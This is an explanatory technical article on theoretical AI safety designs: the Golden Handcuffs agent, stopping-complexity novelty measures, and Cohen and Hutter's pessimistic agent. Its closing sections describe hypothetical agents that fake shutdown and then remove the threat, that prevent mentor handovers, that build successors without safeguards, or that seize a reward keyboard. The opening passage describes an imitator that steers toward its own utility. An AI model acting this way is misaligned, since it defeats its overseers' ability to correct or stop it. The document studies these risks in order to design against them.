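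A hypothesis with a weight of 2^(−130) could change AIXI's estimate of an action by no more than 2^(−130). A KL budget depends on the logarithm of the weight, however, so an agent with a budget of 130 bits can carry out the whole plan. No one has to rig the universal computer, because d is finite on every universal computer, though its size varies. The switching hypothesis also doesn't need anyone inside the program who wants to deceive the user. It predicts that the demonstrator will start to maximise the agent's own utility function, and the agent has its own reason to make that prediction come true.

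## The Golden Handcuffs agent: using doubt about novelty as a brake

In the form-filing example, the punishing environment needed a weight of 78% to keep the agent obedient, because the worst possible punishment was a reward of 0. A harsher punishment requires less weight. If the punishment were a reward of minus one trillion, a weight of about 7 × 10⁻¹³ would stop the agent from returning the forms.

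Ebtekar and Cohen use this sensitivity as a safety measure. Their Golden Handcuffs agent, proposed in April 2026, is a version of AIXI whose prior allows rewards as low as −L, where L is a large number that the designers choose. The real rewards all lie between 0 and 1. After a long series of good rewards, the agent can gain little from a change and believes it could lose a great deal. If it expects too little future reward, a mentor takes over.

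### The algorithm

The agent judges a policy by its value, a weighted average of the rewards it expects. Each step's reward counts γ times as much as the one before, where γ is a number below 1. With γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts about 37% as much as an immediate one. The optimiser is the part of the agent that, like AIXI, picks the action with the highest value under the mixture ξ. At each step t, the algorithm works as follows:

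1. If a mentor is partway through a period of control, that mentor chooses the action.
2. Otherwise, the agent works out the highest value that any policy could have under ξ. If this is −1 or lower, a mentor chooses the action. This is a safety handover.
3. A random mentor period can also begin, with probability t^(−1/3). The agent draws one of its mentors at random, and that mentor chooses the next ln t / (6(1 − γ)) actions.
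4. If no mentor has control, the optimiser acts.

Real rewards are never negative, so a value of −1 always comes from hypotheses about losses that have not happened. Suppose the agent gives probability p to a reward of −L at every future step. All other rewards are at most 1, so the value is at most 1 − (L + 1)p. A probability of 2/(L + 1) is enough to bring the value down to −1 and trigger a handover, which is about 2 in a trillion if L is a trillion.

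The random periods keep the agent from missing good strategies that its mentors know. In the form-filing example, a mentor who returned a form during a random period would show that the threat was empty. The periods grow longer over time so that the agent can see the delayed effects of a mentor's actions.

These periods become rare only slowly. With γ = 0.99, each free step around step one million has a 1% chance of starting a period, which lasts 230 steps, so mentors are in control about 70% of the time. At step one trillion, they are still in control about 4% of the time.

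### Measuring novelty by when a program would stop

The agent's doubt should be greatest when something happens for the first time. To measure novelty, Ebtekar and Cohen use stopping complexity, the length of the shortest program that reads a history step by step and halts at the present moment.

*Plain stopping time and conditional complexities revisited* (Andreev, Posobin and Shen, 2017) explains the idea with directions for a driver on a long road. "Take the Nth exit" needs about log₂ N bits. "Take the first exit after the first bridge" is short however far away the bridge is. "Take the last exit before the bridge" isn't allowed, because the driver can't recognise that exit when they reach it.

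The measure comes from a theory of prediction without probabilities. In *Universal probability-free prediction*, Vovk and Pavlovic (2016) start from Karl Popper's view that a scientific law must rule something out. They represent a law as a list of the histories that would refute it, and they require that a program be able to produce this list. The complexity of a moment is the length of the shortest description of a law that fails at that moment. They call this "time complexity" and use it to identify rare events, when a predictor's errors can be excused.

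Vovk and Pavlovic also show that the stopping complexity never exceeds the complexity of the history's length by more than a constant, since a program can always count steps. It can be much lower if the history contains landmarks that a program can recognise and stop at. A run of zeros has no landmarks, so its stopping complexity is the complexity of its length.

The stopping probability of a history h, written M_stop(h), is the chance that a program made of random coin flips halts exactly at the end of h:

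M_stop(h) = Σ 2^(−length of p), summed over every program p that halts there.

A program can halt only once as it reads a history, so the stopping probabilities of all the moments in one history add up to at most 1. At most 1,024 moments can therefore have a stopping probability of 1/1,024 or more, so even a history that never ends has a limited number of moments that novel.

An unprecedented event makes the present moment easy to specify. If E has just happened for the first time, the program "read until the test for E succeeds, then halt" halts at the present moment, and its length is K(E) bits plus a constant. If E has just happened for the nth time, the program must also specify n, which takes another K(n) bits.

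### Turning a stopping program into a disastrous world

The safety theorem links a high stopping probability to a low value. Its proof resembles the proof of the imitation theorem, but the switching hypotheses here are about the world and not about a demonstrator:

1. Take any program p that models the world and fits the history so far, and any program q that halts at the present moment.
2. A fixed piece of code, b bits long, runs both. It passes on p's predictions until q halts, and from then on it predicts a reward of −L at every step.
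3. Random coin flips produce the fixed code with probability 2^(−b) and a suitable q with probability M_stop(h). These combined programs therefore hold at least 2^(−b) × M_stop(h) of the posterior weight.
4. The value is then at most 1 − (L + 1) × 2^(−b) × M_stop(h). This is −1 or lower whenever M_stop(h) is at least 2^(b+1)/(L + 1).

This argument holds with certainty for every history so, as in the imitation theorem, the past record does not weaken it. The proof also does not assume that the true world is among the agent's hypotheses.

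The same reasoning applies to the history extended by an action the optimiser is considering. If the action would itself create a very novel moment, its value is at most −1. The optimiser acts only if its best action has a value above −1, so it never takes such an action.

### How large L must be

Combining the theorem with the bound on stopping complexity gives a condition on L. If the optimiser takes an action that makes E happen for the nth time, then

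n log₂²(n + 1) > L × 2^(−K(E)−C),

where C is a constant that depends on the universal computer. For n = 1, this is impossible if

L ≥ 2^(K(E)+C).

With L at least this large, the optimiser never triggers E unless a mentor has already done so. The designers don't have to describe E or even think of it, because the guarantee covers every event whose test is short enough.

For example, if C is 10 bits and L is 2⁴⁰ (about 1.1 × 10¹²), the guarantee covers every event with a complexity of 30 bits or less.

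The condition for larger n shows how long the protection lasts. Take the event "a form in Icelandic has arrived at some point", which becomes true when the form arrives and stays true. Its nth occurrence is the nth step since the arrival. If the event takes 15 bits to recognise, the mentors keep control for at least 430 steps. The optimiser can regain control only when the number of steps since the arrival is complicated enough.

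This also helps with harmful outcomes that have no short description. A fraud may be hard to define, but it might begin with the agent's first access to a bank account, which is easier to recognise. The optimiser would not be the first to take that step. But if a mentor took that step for good reasons, the extra protection would eventually end.

### The price in handovers

Every extra bit of protection doubles L, and a larger L makes the agent call on its mentors more often. Ebtekar and Cohen prove that

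expected number of steps with a value of −1 or lower ≤ L/(1 − γ) × ln(1/w(μ)),

where w(μ) is the prior weight of the true world. The proof adds up the agent's fears over its lifetime. The agent gives some probability to a negative reward at each coming step, and whenever the real reward is not negative, the hypotheses behind that fear lose weight. For rewards one step ahead, these probabilities add up to at most ln(1/w(μ)) on average, much like the probabilities of a one after a run of zeros. For rewards s steps ahead, the total is at most s times as large, and discounting turns the sum over all distances into the factor 1/(1 − γ). The value can fall to −1 only if the discounted probability of a negative reward is at least 1/L, so each handover uses up at least 1/L of a finite total.

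With L = 2⁴⁰, γ = 0.99 and a world whose shortest program is 1,000 bits long, the upper bound is 7.6 × 10¹⁶ steps, or 2.4 billion years at one step per second. The true number could be far smaller, and novelty seems to account for little of it. The stopping probabilities add up to at most 1, so the safety theorem can force at most about 5.5 × 10¹¹ handovers in any history for this L.

The condition on L also implies a minimum time before the optimiser can act. If a trivial event E happens at every step, its nth occurrence is step n, so the optimiser can't act until n log₂²(n + 1) exceeds L × 2^(−K(E)−C). The table sets L to the smallest value that protects against an event of the given complexity. It assumes that C is 10 bits and ignores the few bits needed to describe the trivial event.

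| Complexity of the event | L | Mentors choose at least the first | Expected safety handovers at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 bits | 1.0 × 10⁶ | 37 steps | 7.3 × 10¹⁰ |
| 30 bits | 1.1 × 10¹² | 2.4 million steps | 7.6 × 10¹⁶ |
| 50 bits | 1.2 × 10¹⁸ | 7 × 10¹¹ steps | 8.0 × 10²² |

At one step per second, the minimum is 28 days in the second row and about 23,000 years in the third. The minimum does not depend on C, because a larger C raises the required L and the threshold for the trivial event by the same factor. People could plausibly supervise an agent for 28 days, but protection against a 50-bit event would be impractical for an agent that really used a universal prior.

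Nobody has calculated C, which includes the length of the code that combines the two programs. We also don't know how complex the events designers fear are. An agent that sees the world through a camera might need thousands of bits to recognise an injured person, and L would then have to exceed 2 to the power of that number.

### What the agent achieves

Ebtekar and Cohen also prove that the agent learns to do about as well as its best mentor. For any fixed ε > 0, the expected number of steps, out of the first T, at which the agent's value is at least ε below the best mentor's grows more slowly than T^(2/3+ε). The share of such steps therefore tends to zero. The comparison excludes any mentor whom the agent almost never draws in the random periods.

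For finite T, they bound the expected sum of the squared shortfalls. The bound contains the term

4(L + 2)²/ε² × T^(2/3) × ln(1/w(μ)),

where ε is now the smallest probability with which the agent draws any of the mentors in the comparison. The factor L² appears because a large L magnifies small errors in the agent's forecasts. With a single mentor and the figures from the table's second row, the whole bound exceeds T until T reaches about 4 × 10⁸². No shortfall can be larger than 1, so the sum of their squares can never exceed T anyway. Before then, the bound tells designers nothing about how well the agent will do.

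The comparison also restarts at every step, measuring the agent against a mentor who takes over from the agent's present position, not one who has been in charge from the beginning. If the optimiser has already broken a machine for good, the mentor would have to work with the broken machine too, so the agent's shortfall from then on could be zero. This makes a guarantee possible in worlds with irreversible mistakes. To prevent such mistakes, designers have to rely on the safety theorem, which covers only events with short descriptions.

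The agent may also do better than its mentors. The optimiser can combine what it learns from several of them and exploit patterns they missed, as long as this requires nothing too novel.

### The pessimistic agent of 2020

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes the closest predecessor, an agent that is cautious because it assumes the worst. Its rewards stay between 0 and 1. The agent ranks its world-models by posterior weight and keeps the top ones until their combined weight reaches a fraction β of the total. It then chooses the policy with the highest minimum value across this set. The pessimistic imitator also takes a minimum over plausible hypotheses, but its hypotheses describe what a person would do.

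The 2020 agent has a more complicated rule for calling on its mentor. It draws one world-model and one model of the mentor at random, according to their weights, and calculates how well the modelled mentor would do in that world. The mentor acts if the result exceeds the agent's pessimistic value by more than a random margin, or if the pessimistic value is 0.

Cohen and Hutter illustrate the benefit with two theories about where reward comes from. In the first, the reward is whatever number is typed on a certain keyboard, and in the second, it reflects how satisfied the operators are. An ordinary Bayesian agent could gain by seizing the keyboard to find out which theory is right. The pessimistic agent judges the plan by the less favourable theory, under which seizing the keyboard earns little because it would annoy the operators. Cohen and Hutter present this as an informal argument and warn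 against treating the matter as settled.

Their safety proof relies on a copy of the true world, μ_E, that pays 0 forever once E happens. While μ_E is in the set, triggering E has a pessimistic value of 0, so the agent either does something else or calls the mentor. The probability that the agent is never the first to trigger E is at least

1 − (1 − β)/(c_E × w(μ)),

where c_E is the weight of μ_E relative to that of μ.

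| | Agent of 2020 | Golden Handcuffs agent |
|---|---|---|
| Source of caution | Worst case among plausible worlds | Possible reward of −L |
| Never the first to trigger E | With high probability, if β is close enough to 1 | Always, if L ≥ 2^(K(E)+C) |
| Must the true world be among the hypotheses for this? | Yes | No |
| Performance | At least matches one mentor in the limit, with no rate | Matches the best of several mentors, with a rate |

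The β needed for a given guarantee depends heavily on w(μ). Suppose that the true world takes 1,000 bits to describe and that c_E is 2^(−40). For a 99% guarantee, 1 − β would have to be below about 10⁻³¹⁵, so the agent would have to take almost every conceivable world into account. Cohen and Hutter propose letting the mentor act alone at first, as with the pessimistic imitator. If μ's weight had reached one half by the end of that period, 1 − β would only have to be below about 5 × 10⁻¹⁵.

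Even that is much stricter than the level of pessimism at which they argue the agent would be useful. They say people "very often" fail to exploit patterns that are 99% likely to be real. An agent that is 99% pessimistic could profit from those patterns, but the safety theorem requires far more pessimism.

Cohen and Hutter also give an example in which the agent departs from its mentor no matter how pessimistic the agent is. The mentor tosses a fair coin at every step, earning a reward of 1 for heads and ½ for tails. The agent sensibly learns to choose heads more than half the time. An observer testing whether the coin is fair will then eventually become 99% sure that it isn't, which would probably never happen with the mentor alone.

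The event "the observer is 99% sure" is itself unprecedented, so the safety theorem applies to it. With β close to 1, the mentor will almost certainly make the final choice. The agent builds up the run of heads and calls on the mentor at the last moment, and the mentor's fair coin happens to land heads. If the unprecedented event is a catastrophe, the mentor therefore has to be safe in positions it would never have reached by itself. Ebtekar and Cohen acknowledge the same problem for their agent, whose mentors inherit the consequences of other policies' actions.

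### Limits of the proposal

No computer can run the Golden Handcuffs agent, because ξ is incomputable and no program can always decide whether the value has fallen to −1. Cohen and Hutter avoid this in principle by restricting the world-models to programs that run within a time limit, which protects against events that a program can recognise quickly. The resulting algorithm is still far too slow to use. Ebtekar and Cohen hope that existing machine-learning methods could approximate their agent, and they see the pessimistic reward model of Xu and colleagues as an encouraging sign. They report no experiments and say that tests are needed to show whether any value of L gives a useful balance between safety and performance.

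The agent also avoids harmless novelty. On the assumptions used for runs of zeros, 2⁴⁰ takes 17 bits to describe, so with L = 2⁴⁰ and C = 10, mentors would take over for about 150 steps when the step count reached 2⁴⁰, even if nothing else had changed. As with the pessimistic imitator, a more serious loss is a cure that no mentor could find. The optimiser can't reach it either if there is a short test for whether the patient has recovered. Ebtekar and Cohen suggest that more capable or adventurous mentors might help if their safety can be formally verified, but verifying it would itself be hard.

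An agent that lost reward whenever a mentor took over might try to prevent handovers. The optimiser plans as though it will always stay in control, so it has no reason to prevent them. A similar approach to shutdown buttons makes an agent plan as though nobody will ever press the button. Ebtekar and Cohen warn that if such an agent learns its operators would scrap it for ignoring the button, it may pretend to shut down and then look for ways to remove the threat. They expect their own agent to be more robust because the handover depends on its internal estimate of value rather than an outside signal, but they have not proved this.

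They also warn that the agent might build a successor without handcuffs. A mentor who then took control of the original agent might be unable to stop the successor. The safety theorem would prevent the optimiser from completing the first successor if a short program could recognise its completion in the history. But a successor might be hard to tell apart from ordinary software, and the optimiser could build it in many steps, each resembling something a mentor has already done.
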